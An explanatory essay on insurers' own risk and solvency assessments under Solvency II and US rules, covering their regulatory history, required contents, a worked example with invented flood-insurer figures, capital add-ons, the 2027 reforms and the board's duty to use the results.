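# The own view of risk and the use test in insurers' own risk and solvency assessments (ORSA)

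## Why regulators asked insurers to assess themselves

An own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) is an insurer's internal assessment of its risks and of the capital it needs, now and over its planning period. Insurers in the European Union must carry one out under Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive, the EU's law on insurers' capital, governance and reporting. The EU adopted the directive in 2009 and has applied it since 2016. In the United States, larger insurers must carry one out under state laws that follow a model act of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state insurance regulators. Regulators in both places already set minimum capital by formula. The ORSA is an additional requirement, and it is unusual because the insurer chooses the method and works out the answer itself.

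### How an insurer fails and what capital is for

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. In between, it holds investments and records an estimate of what it will have to pay, called technical provisions. It fails when the investments turn out to be worth less than the claims. This can happen because it charged too little, estimated claims too low, lost money on its investments, or bought too little reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Customers can do little about it. The Bank of England (2012), preparing to take over insurance supervision in the UK, pointed out that people with products such as annuities cannot easily switch insurer and may wait many years for their money.

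Capital is the cushion. Under Solvency II, an insurer's own funds are the capital it actually has available to absorb losses: roughly, its assets minus its liabilities. The law then sets a Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the capital an insurer must hold to cover its losses over one year with 99.5% probability. If $L$ is the loss of own funds over the next twelve months, the SCR is the amount for which

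$$P(L \le \mathrm{SCR}) = 0.995,$$

so a loss bigger than the SCR should come about once in two hundred years.

An insurer with assets of €500 million and liabilities of €400 million has own funds of €100 million. If its SCR is €60 million, its own funds cover the requirement 1.67 times. If it then loses €50 million, it still has more than enough assets to pay every claim it expects, so it is solvent in the ordinary sense. But its own funds have fallen to €50 million, which is below the SCR, so it is no longer solvent in the regulator's sense, and the supervisor will demand a plan to restore them. Regulators deliberately set the stricter standard so that supervisors can step in while the insurer still has money left.

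Most EU insurers calculate their SCR with the standard formula, a common calculation that applies prescribed shocks to factors such as share prices, interest rates and claims, then combines the resulting losses using prescribed allowances for diversification. The formula belongs to the first of Solvency II's three pillars, which sets the rules on valuation and capital. Pillar 2 covers insurers' governance and risk management, and how supervisors review them. Pillar 3 covers reporting and public disclosure. The ORSA is part of Pillar 2 and does not replace the SCR.

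A common formula has to cover every insurer in the market, so it is designed around an average one. An insurer with an unusual product, or with investments that fall just when its claims rise, may carry much more risk than its SCR reflects. The formula also covers only the next year, while a board that plans to enter a new market is making decisions for the next three or five. With the formula alone, an insurer that met its SCR would have no legal reason to assess its risks further.

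### What supervisors found behind the failures

European supervisors had evidence for this worry before anyone drafted Solvency II. In May 2001 the European Commission began the review of insurance regulation that led to the Directive, and the conference of EU insurance supervisors set up a working group under Paul Sharma of the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) to study how insurers had got into trouble. The group's report, McDonnell's *Prudential Supervision of Insurance Undertakings* (2002), became known as the Sharma Report.

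The group worked from two surveys and a set of case studies, mostly covering 1996 to 2001. In one survey, it counted 85 failing insurers, meaning those whose supervisor had imposed a rescue plan or withdrawn their licence. In the other, it collected about 155 "near misses", in which the insurer still met the EU capital requirement but the supervisor felt it had to intervene. For the case studies, national supervisors brought 21 cases from their confidential files and traced each loss back to its origins.

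In all 21 cases, the group found a chain of causes that began inside the firm, with managers who lacked the necessary skills or were too willing to take risks, or with a parent company that used the insurer for its own ends. Weak controls followed, then a bad decision about risk, such as setting prices too low or concentrating investments too heavily. The losses might appear only after an external event, such as a fall in interest rates or a storm. When the group compared firms that had faced the same shock, including the European storms of December 1999, the one in serious difficulty nearly always had an earlier weakness in management or operations. Supervisors had spotted and dealt with the internal causes before the external shock in only two of the 21 cases.

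In the surveys, by contrast, supervisors mostly blamed technical decisions about underwriting or investment, and they named underpricing or mispricing as the main cause for eight of the 20 firms that closed for good. McDonnell attributed the difference to method, since the surveys asked for a single main cause and the case studies for all of them. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much management contributed. The group had picked its cases to cover every type of risk, not at random, and the people who judged the managers knew which firms had failed, which made "poor management" an easy verdict. The group had no matching sample of badly managed insurers that survived, and it gave no count for its comparison of firms under the same shock, the closest it had to a control. The finding is better evidence that failures usually involve management problems than that bad management predicts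 failure. EU supervisors later built a larger record, EIOPA's *Failures and near misses* (2019), which covers 180 insurers in 31 countries between 1999 and 2016.

The group had a stronger case on capital, because the near misses were by definition cases that the capital rule had not flagged. The law firm Pinsent Masons explained in *FSA tells insurers to plan now for Solvency II* that those older rules required capital against insurance risks but not against market, credit or operational ones. Even a better formula would not have captured every combination of risks. One insurer in the case studies guaranteed other people's debts and had put its own money into commercial property, so a deep recession hit both at once. The group did not want supervisors to ban such combinations, because there were too many to list and it thought supervisors should not take risk decisions for firms. Firms therefore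 had to look for these combinations themselves. The group still wanted to keep capital requirements, since only three of the 85 failing insurers recovered without outside help and 32 survived through fresh capital.

Two more observations point towards the ORSA. Supervisors rarely took action against bad managers, partly because they found mismanagement hard to prove and expected legal challenges. The group also thought that building an internal model of a firm's risks could improve management by making senior people go through those risks systematically. A good part of the case for compulsory self-assessment rests on this second claim, but the group offered no measurements to support it.

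The same case studies show that an insurer's assessment of itself can be unreliable. One supervisor asked life insurers how exposed they were to falling interest rates, given the returns they had guaranteed to customers. At one firm, management and the internal actuary reviewed the question only superficially and reported no problems. The firm breached its capital requirement shortly afterwards.

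### The British forerunner

The UK tried compulsory self-assessment first. From 1 January 2005 the FSA required each insurer to produce an individual capital assessment (ICA). *Individual Capital Assessments*, a 2005 briefing by the consultancy Watson Wyatt, described the ICA as the insurer's own assessment of the capital its risks required. Each insurer had to cover six kinds of risk (insurance, market, credit, liquidity, operational and group) and calculate the capital it would need to survive a year as severe as would be expected once in two hundred years. Solvency II later adopted the same standard for the SCR.

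According to Mondaq's *Insurance Market Update* (2005), the FSA also expected firms to build the calculation into their own risk management, which it called the "Use Test". Under the Financial Reporting Council's *GN46 Individual Capital Assessment*, professional guidance for actuaries, the methods and assumptions in the ICA should be consistent with those behind management decisions, such as the choice of investment strategy.

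The supervisor then reviewed the assessment and replied with its own capital figure, called individual capital guidance. If a firm objected, the FSA had to decide whether to insist by changing the terms of the firm's licence, and the firm could challenge that before a tribunal, as Haken explained in *Bob Haken looks at how insurance firms are responding*. After a year the FSA had received about 100 assessments and given roughly a third of the firms guidance that was higher than their own figures. Canadian Underwriter reported in October 2005 that the FSA had complained that insurers were underestimating the capital they needed and that some relied too much on the actions they expected to take in a crisis.

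By the end of the first full round, the gap between insurers' own capital figures and the FSA's was fairly small. General (non-life) insurers put their requirement at £14 billion and the FSA added £1.8 billion, about 13%, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Industry ICA reviews impress regulator*. Insurance Times' *Review of insurers' have taken significant steps to delivering risk-based capital management* reported that the FSA still thought insurers underestimated the capital they needed, but credited them with significant progress in identifying and measuring their risks.

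This is hard to interpret. Capital costs shareholders money, so insurers have a reason to underestimate how much they need, and the totals suggest that general insurers as a group did not underestimate it by much. But every firm knew that the FSA would check its figure, and a firm can also close the gap by learning which number the FSA will accept. The FSA made that easier over time. Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Regulator pads out ICAs principles* reported that the FSA began with few prescriptive rules, then conceded that the industry needed "greater clarity and certainty about our expectations" and issued more detailed principles. Such guidance helps firms that are unsure what is expected, but it also leaves a little less of the assessment to their own judgement.

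The Association of British Insurers, the insurers' trade body, polled 24 general insurers and reported that they saw benefits in the regime and believed it had helped to embed a risk-based approach to calculating capital, though they wanted better dialogue with the FSA, according to Insurance Journal's *ABI Surveys ICAS Implementation* (2006). The association also called the regime an important part of the business, not simply a compliance function. This praise should be discounted somewhat, because the firms were describing their own conduct and because, as Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Insurers take to ICAS regime* noted, the association wanted the British regime to serve as the blueprint for Solvency II.

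### AIG and the spread of the idea

In the United States, the push came from a single failure, that of American International Group (AIG) in 2008. AIG owned many insurance companies, but the losses that brought it down arose in AIG Financial Products, a London-based part of the group that was not an insurer. State regulators had supervised the insurance companies but had no good view of the whole group. NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, the association's account of the US regime, says this gap led to its Solvency Modernization Initiative and, in November 2011, to the US ORSA. Pooser and Walker's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2015) adds the fear of contagion, that trouble in one company would spread to others in its group and beyond.

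AIG's rescue explains when regulators adopted self-assessment better than it explains where the idea came from. Pooser and Walker note that the NAIC was already moving its examinations towards governance and risk culture in January 2007, and later borrowed from Solvency II and international standards. The European Commission published its Solvency II proposal in July 2007, more than a year before the rescue.

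NAMIC's *Group Capital* (2018), a position paper from a US insurers' lobby, argues that no amount of capital could have eliminated the AIG problem. The lobby was opposing international capital standards, but if it is right, the case for examining the risks themselves is stronger. However, AIG's own managers would have written the ORSA, so it would have helped only if they had been willing to doubt a profitable business, or if a regulator had noticed what they left out.

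The international standard, Insurance Core Principle 16, calls for supervisors to require each insurer to perform an ORSA as part of its enterprise risk management (ERM), the practice of managing all of a firm's risks together instead of department by department. The standard comes from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions. The IAIS's *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) lists versions of this requirement in Canada, Singapore, Switzerland, South Africa, Bermuda, Zimbabwe and Peru. In August 2026, the Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago told insurers in its *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guideline* not to rely solely on the regulatory capital framework.

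Formal adoption has run ahead of practice. In the IAIS's *Aggregate Report of Peer Review of Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes* (2024), 63% of members largely observed the principle and 28% partly did, but only a few had comprehensive ERM and ORSA frameworks fully in place. Peru's first trial in 2024 shows how little of an early assessment can be the insurer's own. Insurers there used the regulator's capital model as their main framework, with some adjusted shocks. Where they could use their own models, they did so mainly for one kind of investment risk. The regulator was pleased that the results were easy to compare.

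### Ownership and box-ticking

Regulators in many countries thus require insurers to carry out a self-assessment that is of little use unless the insurers take it seriously. It is unclear whether a legal requirement makes boards take ownership of their risks or only produces a document. The same question applies to AI developers who assess the dangers of their own models. The IAIS acknowledges that insurers may at first treat the ORSA as a compliance exercise, and that many hand the first one to outside consultants, which hinders ownership. Telling the two outcomes apart requires evidence beyond a well-written report.

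The most direct evidence that an insurer uses its ORSA is a decision that the assessment changed. For example, the insurer buys more reinsurance, drops a product or holds back a dividend, and its records show that it had planned otherwise before the assessment. Citing the ORSA to support a choice already made is box-ticking. One year without a changed decision isn't evidence either way, since a sound assessment of a sound plan should change nothing. If ten years of assessments never change a decision, it is more likely that the insurer treats the ORSA as paperwork.

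Board members who take responsibility for the assessment send back a stress test that is too mild or ask which assumption drives the result, and sometimes the figures change. Such challenges are better evidence of the board's involvement than a signature, which shows only that the paper reached the meeting.

Unwelcome findings, such as that the firm needs more capital than the SCR or that a profitable line is badly priced, are probably the hardest to fake. A firm also has the most reason to keep them from its supervisor, and the IAIS accepts that insurers will share them openly only if they do not fear punishment. The easiest report to fake is one that repeats last year's text with new dates. The IAIS's simple remedy is to have insurers submit the report with changes tracked against the previous year's.

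## The insurer's own view of how much capital it needs

A supervisor can compare an ORSA report with last year's to see whether the text has changed, but can't tell from this comparison whether the capital figure is the insurer's own judgement or a copy of the SCR. This is hard to check because Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive prescribes what the assessment must cover but leaves the method to the insurer. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, took the same approach when it drafted guidelines. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the guidelines concentrated on what the ORSA should achieve rather than how to perform it, and EIOPA expected insurers to have the expertise to find practical solutions themselves.

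### What the assessment must contain

The insurer must assess its overall solvency needs, which are the capital and other means it judges necessary given its specific risk profile, its approved risk tolerance limits (how much loss its board is prepared to accept) and its business strategy. Two insurers with the same SCR can therefore correctly reach different figures. For example, a mutual insurer, which belongs to its customers and cannot sell shares after a bad year, might reasonably decide to hold more capital than a listed competitor with the same policies.

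The insurer must also assess whether it complies continuously with the rules on capital and technical provisions. An insurer that meets its SCR when it closes its accounts could miss it three months later, so it needs some idea of what would cause a shortfall. The rules let some life insurers adjust the interest rates they use to value long-term liabilities, which usually lowers the recorded liabilities and so raises own funds. These insurers must check compliance both with and without the adjustments. If an insurer had an SCR of €100 million and own funds of €120 million, €30 million of which came from such an adjustment, it would have only €90 million without the adjustment and would fail the second check.

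Finally, the insurer must judge how significantly its risks deviate from the assumptions behind its SCR. For mortality risk, for instance, the standard formula assumes an immediate, permanent 15% rise in death rates, according to Hausruckinger and Hanika's *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation* (2026). An insurer that covers the workforce of a single mine should question that figure, since one accident could kill many of those workers.

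Insurers that calculate their SCR with an internal model, which the supervisor must approve, must make the same comparison. At the end of 2023 only 148 individual insurers and 31 groups had an approved full or partial model, but these insurers wrote more than half of the European market's premiums, according to Hausruckinger and Hanika. Their SCR already reflects much of their own thinking about risk. If an insurer runs its business on a different measure from the regulator's, such as losses over three years or a stricter probability, it must show how it converts its internal figures into the SCR's one-year, 99.5% measure.

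All three parts require processes that identify the risks the insurer faces, or could face, in the short and long term. These processes may be simple in a simple firm, but the insurer must demonstrate the methods it used. It must repeat the assessment regularly, and without delay after any significant change in its risk profile, such as a merger or a move into a new kind of insurance, and report the results to its supervisor each time. Insurers publish a description of their ORSA process every year, but they normally share the assessment itself only with the supervisor, so outsiders cannot easily check how often an insurer's own figure differs from its SCR.

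The insurer's own figure does not become a legal minimum, so an EU insurer can report that it needs more capital than its SCR without automatically having to hold more. Under Article 45(7), the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". Solvency II, formally the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), repeats the point in its preamble and adds that no insurer has to build an internal model for its ORSA. This departs from the British ICA, in which the FSA responded to each insurer's assessment with a capital figure of its own.

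### How the two figures can differ

An insurer's own view of risk may lawfully depart from the SCR in at least six ways.

- The insurer can include risks that the SCR omits or measures badly. The SCR deals with risks that someone can put a number on, while the ORSA also covers those that the insurer can only describe, such as damage to its reputation.
- It can look further ahead than one year.
- It can choose a different confidence level. If losses followed a normal distribution, moving from 99.5% to 99.9% would raise the capital needed from 2.58 to 3.09 standard deviations, or about 20%. Insurance losses often have more extreme outcomes than a normal distribution allows, and then the increase is larger.
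- It can value assets and liabilities differently from the regulatory balance sheet. EIOPA's guidelines require it to explain the nature and the purpose of any such difference.
- It can take a different view of diversification, the reduction in total capital that comes from assuming that not everything will go wrong in the same year.
- It can meet a need with something other than capital. More own funds do little for an insurer that might be unable to sell its investments fast enough to pay claims after a storm. It needs ready cash or a credit line. For other risks it might buy reinsurance or stop selling a product.

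The time horizon has the most far-reaching effect, because an insurer's risks change as it carries out its plans. A growing insurer takes on the risk of new policies, and often pays commission on them, before it has earned much from them, so its SCR can rise faster than its own funds. Raising new capital takes time, and investors charge the most for it just after a large loss. An insurer that looks only one year ahead may discover a shortage too late to use the cheaper remedies. In a forward-looking assessment, the insurer therefore projects its balance sheet over its planning period and compares the capital it expects to have with the capital it expects to need at each stage of the plan.

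Insurance Insider reported that EIOPA's draft guidelines no longer required insurers to quantify overall solvency needs separately for each year of the projection. This saves work, and figures for the later years are rough anyway, but it also makes it easier to overlook a capital shortfall in the middle years of a plan that starts and ends with comfortable levels of capital.

### A worked example

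The following insurer and all its figures are invented. It sells home insurance, mostly in one river valley, and has own funds of €150 million. Its SCR comes from two risks, leaving out smaller items: €75 million for losses on investments and €50 million for claims. The formula combines them with a correlation of 0.25, which means that large investment losses and large claims have only a weak tendency to occur together:

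$$\mathrm{SCR} = \sqrt{75^2 + 50^2 + 2 \times 0.25 \times 75 \times 50} = \sqrt{10{,}000} = 100.$$

The two risks add up to €125 million, and a diversification credit of €25 million reduces the insurer's SCR to €100 million.

Its risk managers disagree with the formula on two points. They believe it understates flood risk, because it uses average flood losses for a wide region and most of the insured houses stand close to the river. Their own model suggests another €30 million. They also think the diversification credit is too generous. Much of the insurer's money is in commercial buildings in the same valley, so a bad flood would produce claims and investment losses together. They raise the correlation from 0.25 to 0.53, which gives

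$$\sqrt{75^2 + 50^2 + 2 \times 0.53 \times 75 \times 50} = \sqrt{12{,}100} = 110,$$

and removes €10 million of the credit. The insurer's own need is then

$$100 + 30 + 10 = 140 \text{ million euros}.$$

With own funds of €150 million, the insurer passes both tests, but it has €10 million to spare on its own view compared with €50 million on the regulator's.

The managers then project the balance sheet through a growth plan, under which the insurer will sell many more policies in the valley.

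| € million | Today | Year three of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 100 | 115 |
| Own funds | 150 | 160 |
| Own need | 140 | 165 |
| Own funds minus SCR | 50 | 45 |
| Own funds minus own need | 10 | −5 |

In year three the insurer's own funds would be 139% of its SCR, comfortably above the legal requirement, but €5 million less than the insurer itself thinks it needs. Its own estimate rises faster than the SCR because the new customers live in the valley, where the managers think the formula is most wrong. The supervisor could not demand a recovery plan, since the insurer would have broken no capital rule. Under Article 45(4), the insurer must still take the result into account in its strategic decisions. It could retain €5 million of profit, buy more flood reinsurance, grow more slowly or look for customers on higher ground.

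A stress test helps show why the €5 million matters. If a flood cost the insurer €50 million in year three, its own funds would fall to €110 million, breaching the SCR of €115 million. A loss of that size is quite possible according to the insurer's own flood model.

The result in this example also depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. The managers have few past floods from which to estimate the correlation of 0.53, and a colleague could argue for 0.4. That would cut today's own need by about €4.5 million, and a similar change in year three would nearly close the gap. The flood charge matters just as much. The managers added the €30 million in full, which assumes that flood losses don't diversify with any other risk. If they had included it in the square-root calculation with the other claims, today's own need would have been about €136 million instead of €140 million. A reader who saw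 only the final figure could not tell whether the insurer chose these assumptions because they were right or because they gave a convenient answer. The requirement to demonstrate methods is therefore at least as important as the requirement to produce a number.

An insurer's own estimate of its capital need can also be lower than the SCR. Suppose a second invented insurer has an SCR of €100 million but believes that it needs only €85 million, because the formula gives too little credit for its reinsurance. Its own funds are €95 million, which is €10 million more than its estimate but €5 million less than the SCR, so it must find more capital. Its lower estimate does not reduce the legal requirement. To lower its SCR, the insurer has to use a route that the Directive provides, such as calibrating part of the formula with its own claims data or applying successfully for approval of an internal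 model. The ORSA might still help it to set prices or to prepare that application.

### How an assessment can lead to a capital add-on

The ORSA does not set a capital requirement, but a supervisor can use what it learns from one. Article 45(7) allows changes to the SCR only under a few other articles. For a single insurer, the relevant one is Article 37, which lets the supervisor add an amount, called a capital add-on, to the insurer's SCR after reviewing the firm. The others concern insurance groups.

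The preamble describes three situations that can justify a capital add-on. The standard formula may not fit the insurer's very specific risk profile, an internal model may have significant deficiencies, or the insurer's governance may have failed significantly. The supervisor should use an add-on only as a last resort, when other measures are ineffective or inappropriate. The European Union's legislators called add-ons "exceptional", but explained that supervisors should judge this by each insurer's situation, not by how many add-ons they have imposed across a market. If the fault is in governance or a model, the insurer must make every effort to correct it, and the supervisor keeps the add-on until it has. An add-on may last for years if the reason for it is that the standard formula doesn't fit.

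In the first example, the insurer would report to the supervisor that the formula understates flood risk by €30 million. The supervisor might only ask for more reinsurance. If this failed and the supervisor accepted the insurer's estimate in full, an add-on would raise the SCR from €100 million to €130 million. If the add-on stayed the same, the SCR would be €145 million in year three, and the insurer's margin over the legal requirement would shrink from €45 million to €15 million. The supervisor need not adopt the insurer's figure, because the insurer's view of its own capital need may reflect a longer horizon or a more cautious board, and neither shows that the one-year requirement is wrong.

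Hausruckinger and Hanika cite the German supervisor's decision in 2023 to impose a capital add-on on the life insurer Signal Iduna over deficiencies in its cyber and IT security. They do not trace the decision to anything the insurer had written in its ORSA, so the case is evidence that supervisors impose add-ons, but not that candid self-assessment triggers them. The possibility of an add-on may still make an insurer careful about what it reports, which weakens the protection that Article 45(7) seems to offer.

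### When the insurer's figure matches the SCR

A sceptic can object that this freedom is theoretical. The insurer has to calculate the SCR anyway, using a method the supervisor already accepts. The easiest way to complete an ORSA is to project the SCR over the planning period, call the result "overall solvency needs" and state that the standard formula is appropriate. The insurer's staff then don't have to defend specific assumptions, such as a correlation of 0.53. EIOPA has complained that some insurers fail to align their assessments with their own risk profiles.

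An insurer can, however, reach the same figure as the standard formula without copying it. Legislators intended the formula to reflect the risks of most insurers, and if they succeeded, most insurers that examine it honestly should conclude that it fits them fairly well. A medium-sized motor insurer with a range of customers and a portfolio of government bonds may have no reason to differ from the formula by more than a few per cent. Requiring it to produce a different number would only encourage it to make one up.

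The size of the difference is also a poor guide for supervisors to whether an insurer has its own view of its risks. An insurer that adds 10% to its SCR every year has not formed such a view. Another might add €20 million for cyber risk, subtract €20 million because the shares it holds are safer than average, and arrive exactly at its SCR, having learned two useful things about its business.

A match between an insurer's own capital figure and its SCR is reasoned if the insurer has tested the SCR's assumptions. The insurer should be able to name the assumptions it tested, the data it used and the result that would have changed its mind. The flood insurer could not have met this standard by restating its SCR, because its own records held its customers' addresses. An insurer should repeat the comparison when its business plan changes, since the formula may no longer suit it. The match also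 concerns only the amount of capital, so an insurer that found the SCR entirely adequate would still have to consider risks that capital cannot remedy, such as running short of cash.

### Risks that past data miss

The case for an own view is stronger when a risk is new. Hausruckinger and Hanika compared how EU and US regulation deals with emerging risks, which are new or changing and highly uncertain, such as cyber attacks, pandemics and climate change. They also traced the EU's review of Solvency II through its documents from 2019 to 2025.

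They argue that capital rules inevitably handle such risks poorly because regulators calibrate the rules on historical data. As of 2025, the standard formula had no separate component for cyber risk and covered cyber losses only within broader categories. Earlier research they cite found that this tends to understate the losses, especially for insurers with small cyber portfolios. A single attack can hit many customers at once and cause extreme losses, and the formula reflects neither feature well. Climate change is also hard to capture, because most of its effects lie well beyond the SCR's one-year horizon.

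Regulators can update the standard formula, but they do so late. Its treatment of interest rates proved deficient when rates turned negative, and the 2025 amendments require the test to allow for further falls even from low or negative levels. Crypto-assets are another example. Insurers classify them either as intangible assets, to which the formula applies an 80% loss of value, or as a type of equity, to which it applies a 49% loss. EIOPA has recommended assuming a total loss in every case. An insurer can include a further fall in interest rates or a total loss on its crypto-assets in its next ORSA without waiting for the formula to change.

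Hausruckinger and Hanika conclude that the ORSA is one of the key tools for emerging risks, provided that supervisors make sure insurers act on the results. Their case for the ORSA's importance rests more on logic than on evidence. They show that an ORSA can catch risks that a formula misses, but not that it usually does, because they read laws and official reports rather than a sample of insurers' assessments. They also did not test whether insurers with better assessments suffered smaller losses.

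The closest Hausruckinger and Hanika come to evidence on practice concerns climate change. EIOPA reported in 2022 that only a small minority of insurers used scenarios to assess climate risk in their ORSAs, and then published detailed guidance on doing so. In 2024 it found that the use, quality and scope of these analyses had improved significantly. Hausruckinger and Hanika take this as a sign that detailed guidance works. The guidance may well have helped, but EIOPA had no comparison group, and the Commission had already committed to making climate scenarios compulsory, so insurers could expect the requirement.

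The same facts cast doubt on how far the assessment is an insurer's *own* view. Climate change was a well-known risk in 2022, and Article 45 already required insurers to assess the long-term risks they faced. Yet most did not use scenarios to examine climate risk until their supervisors explained what they wanted. If self-assessment depends on such prompting, it will be weakest for risks that supervisors have also overlooked.

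### What changes in January 2027

EU legislators responded by writing more of the assessment's contents into law. *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) amends Article 45 and adds Article 45a. Member states must put the directive into national law by 29 January 2027, and EU RegCORE's *EIOPA's 2027 Supervisory Reset* (2026) confirms that the revised regime applies from the next day.

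Insurers will then have to analyse the state of the economy and possible developments in financial markets as part of every ORSA. Under the new statutory text, this analysis must cover interest rates, market indices, inflation, connections with other financial firms, and catastrophes such as pandemics and climate change. The text also adds a requirement that insurers assess whether they could pay their debts on time under stress.

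If a supervisor requests it and gives reasons, an insurer must also carry out macroprudential analysis, which looks at the stability of the whole financial system. The insurer has to consider how system-wide problems, such as a credit downturn or many investors crowding into the same assets, might affect it, and whether its own activities could cause trouble for others. This is hard for an insurer to do alone. For example, it may plan to sell corporate bonds in a crisis without knowing that its competitors plan to do the same. Supervisors will therefore collect the results, look at them together and tell insurers what to consider in future assessments. This help is useful, but it makes this part of the assessment less the insurer's own.

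EIOPA had to draft the technical standards that determine which insurers supervisors should select for this analysis, and it published the draft in November 2025. EIOPA's *Final Report on draft RTS on macroprudential analyses in ORSA and PPP* (2025) combines a threshold of €20 billion in assets with risk-based criteria, so that supervisors keep some discretion. The draft will not be binding until the European Commission adopts it. By 15 July 2026, EIOPA had delivered all the legal instruments that the review required of it (EIOPA, 2026).

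The new Article 45a requires every insurer to assess whether its exposure to climate risk is material and to demonstrate its conclusion in the ORSA. If the exposure is material, the insurer must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below two degrees Celsius and one in which it is significantly higher. At least every three years, it must analyse their effect on its business and review the scenarios themselves. The law leaves the insurer to work out what two degrees of warming would mean for its own policies and investments, and an insurer can produce a full report without doing this carefully.

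Smaller insurers can qualify for lighter ORSA rules. An insurer that meets set criteria can notify its supervisor that it is a "small and non-complex undertaking", and it gains that status unless the supervisor objects in time. It may then carry out its ORSA every two years instead of annually, though it must still do a new one immediately after a significant change in its risks. It is exempt from the macroprudential analysis and the climate scenarios, but it must still judge whether its climate exposure is material. Some captives, which insure only the risks of their own corporate group, may also carry out an ORSA every two years if they meet certain conditions, including that they don't provide compulsory liability insurance. Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* reports that the Commission adopted detailed rules for the lighter regime on 29 October 2025, and that insurers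 with simple businesses that don't meet the criteria can ask their supervisor for similar treatment.

These exemptions are sensible if small insurers were producing long reports that nobody used. But they also carry some danger, because a small insurer that operates in a single valley can be much more exposed to one bad event than a large insurer. The European Union's legislators addressed this by letting supervisors demand more frequent assessments and withdraw concessions from a firm whose risk profile changes materially or whose governance is ineffective.

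While the Directive has grown, EIOPA has been cutting its guidance. In April 2026, it proposed shortening 13 sets of Solvency II guidelines, including those on the ORSA (EIOPA, 2026). *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) counts about 83 deletions among 294 individual guidelines, which EIOPA justified by saying that the revised rules made them redundant or that the practice had become established. The shortened versions will apply from 30 January 2027. According to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA does not intend them to lower supervisory expectations.

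Less guidance could make assessments more the insurer's own, because a firm with fewer headings to fill has to decide for itself what matters. However, the Actuarial Association of Europe warned in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) that a practice may have become established because a guideline required it, and could fade as staff leave and their knowledge is lost. The association was writing about supervisors' habits and did not comment on the ORSA guidelines in particular, but its argument fits what happened with climate risk, where insurers' assessments improved after EIOPA had spelled out what it expected.

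## The board's role and the test of use

EU legislators wrote Article 45(4) of the Solvency II Directive to stop insurers from working out how much capital they need and then ignoring the answer. It requires the ORSA to be "an integral part of the business strategy" and requires insurers to take it into account continuously in their strategic decisions. The duty therefore continues after the board approves the yearly report. If an insurer finishes its ORSA in April and considers buying a competitor in October, it must consider how the purchase would change the April result.

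Article 45(4) requires a board to take the assessment's results into account, but the board may still decide against them. If it learns that its plan would leave the insurer with less capital than the insurer thinks it needs, it may decide that the plan is worth the risk and still comply, as long as it weighed the finding. This leaves decisions with the board, but it also makes the duty hard to enforce, because a supervisor has to distinguish a board that considered a finding and rejected it from one that never considered it.

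### The use test for internal models

People sometimes call this duty a "use test", as the FSA did with the British ICA. In Solvency II, however, the term refers to Article 120, which applies only to the internal models that some insurers use to calculate their SCR. Article 120 requires these insurers to demonstrate that they use the model widely and that it plays an important role in their governance, including risk management, decision-making, capital allocation and the ORSA. They must also calculate their SCR about as often as they use the model for other purposes. An insurer that uses its model every quarter to allocate capital would struggle to justify calculating its SCR only once a year.

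The use test counters an insurer's motive to build a model that produces a low SCR by giving the insurer a reason to want an accurate one. If managers must also rely on the model to set prices, a model that understates flood risk will lead them to sell flood cover too cheaply, and the shareholders will bear the losses.

This reasoning has a gap. Managers often use a model to compare risks, for instance to decide which line of business should get more capital, so Article 121 requires a model to rank risks well enough for wide use in the firm. But a model that understates every risk by 20% ranks them as well as an accurate one, so an insurer could use it every day and still have an SCR that is 20% too low. The Directive therefore also requires the insurer to test the model's results against experience, explain its profits and losses each year using the model's risk categories, and document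 the circumstances in which the model does not work effectively.

The ORSA duty and Article 120 both aim to make a firm act on its own measurements, but the ORSA duty is weaker. Before an insurer may calculate its SCR with an internal model, it must send the supervisor documentary evidence that it uses the model. If it later falls short, it must present a plan to restore compliance or show that the effect is immaterial, and if it fails to carry out the plan, the supervisor can make it return to the standard formula. An ORSA needs no advance approval, and Article 45 requires the insurer to demonstrate its methods but doesn't explicitly require it to demonstrate use. A supervisor who suspects that a board ignores its ORSA can order the insurer to improve its governance, but would first have to show that this is happening, and the Sharma Report had already found that mismanagement was hard to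 prove.

Unlike the use test, the ORSA duty applies to firms that use the standard formula as well as to those with an internal model. Where an insurer has a model, the two duties overlap. The model must play an important role in the ORSA, but the insurer should also use the ORSA to question whether the model still fits its risks, according to EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 11/008* (2012).

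### What EIOPA expects of boards

Article 40 makes the board ultimately responsible for the insurer's compliance with the whole Directive, although Article 45 does not mention the board. EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment*, which have applied since January 2016, set out what this responsibility means for the ORSA. The board should take an active part, which includes steering how the insurer performs the assessment and challenging the results.

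A board can steer the ORSA partly through the ORSA policy, which it must approve. The policy describes the process and explains how the insurer's risks, risk limits and overall solvency needs are related. It also sets out how often staff run stress tests, what quality of data they need, and which events require an ORSA outside the normal schedule. The list of events is especially useful because the board approves it in advance. If the list includes any new line of business, a manager in the middle of a deal cannot decide that the new line is too small to need an assessment.

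In its explanatory text on the guidelines, EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) describes what challenge involves. Directors should question which risks the staff have identified, how they have measured them, and the assumptions behind the SCR. They should also instruct managers on what to do if certain risks materialise. They approve the insurer's capital plan, which must include alternatives for unexpectedly bad conditions.

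Steering an assessment can conflict with challenging it. Directors who chose the method have less reason to question the result, and those who badly want to expand the business may choose a method that favours expansion. The Directive's requirement for an independent internal audit function offers some protection, although the auditors report to the same board.

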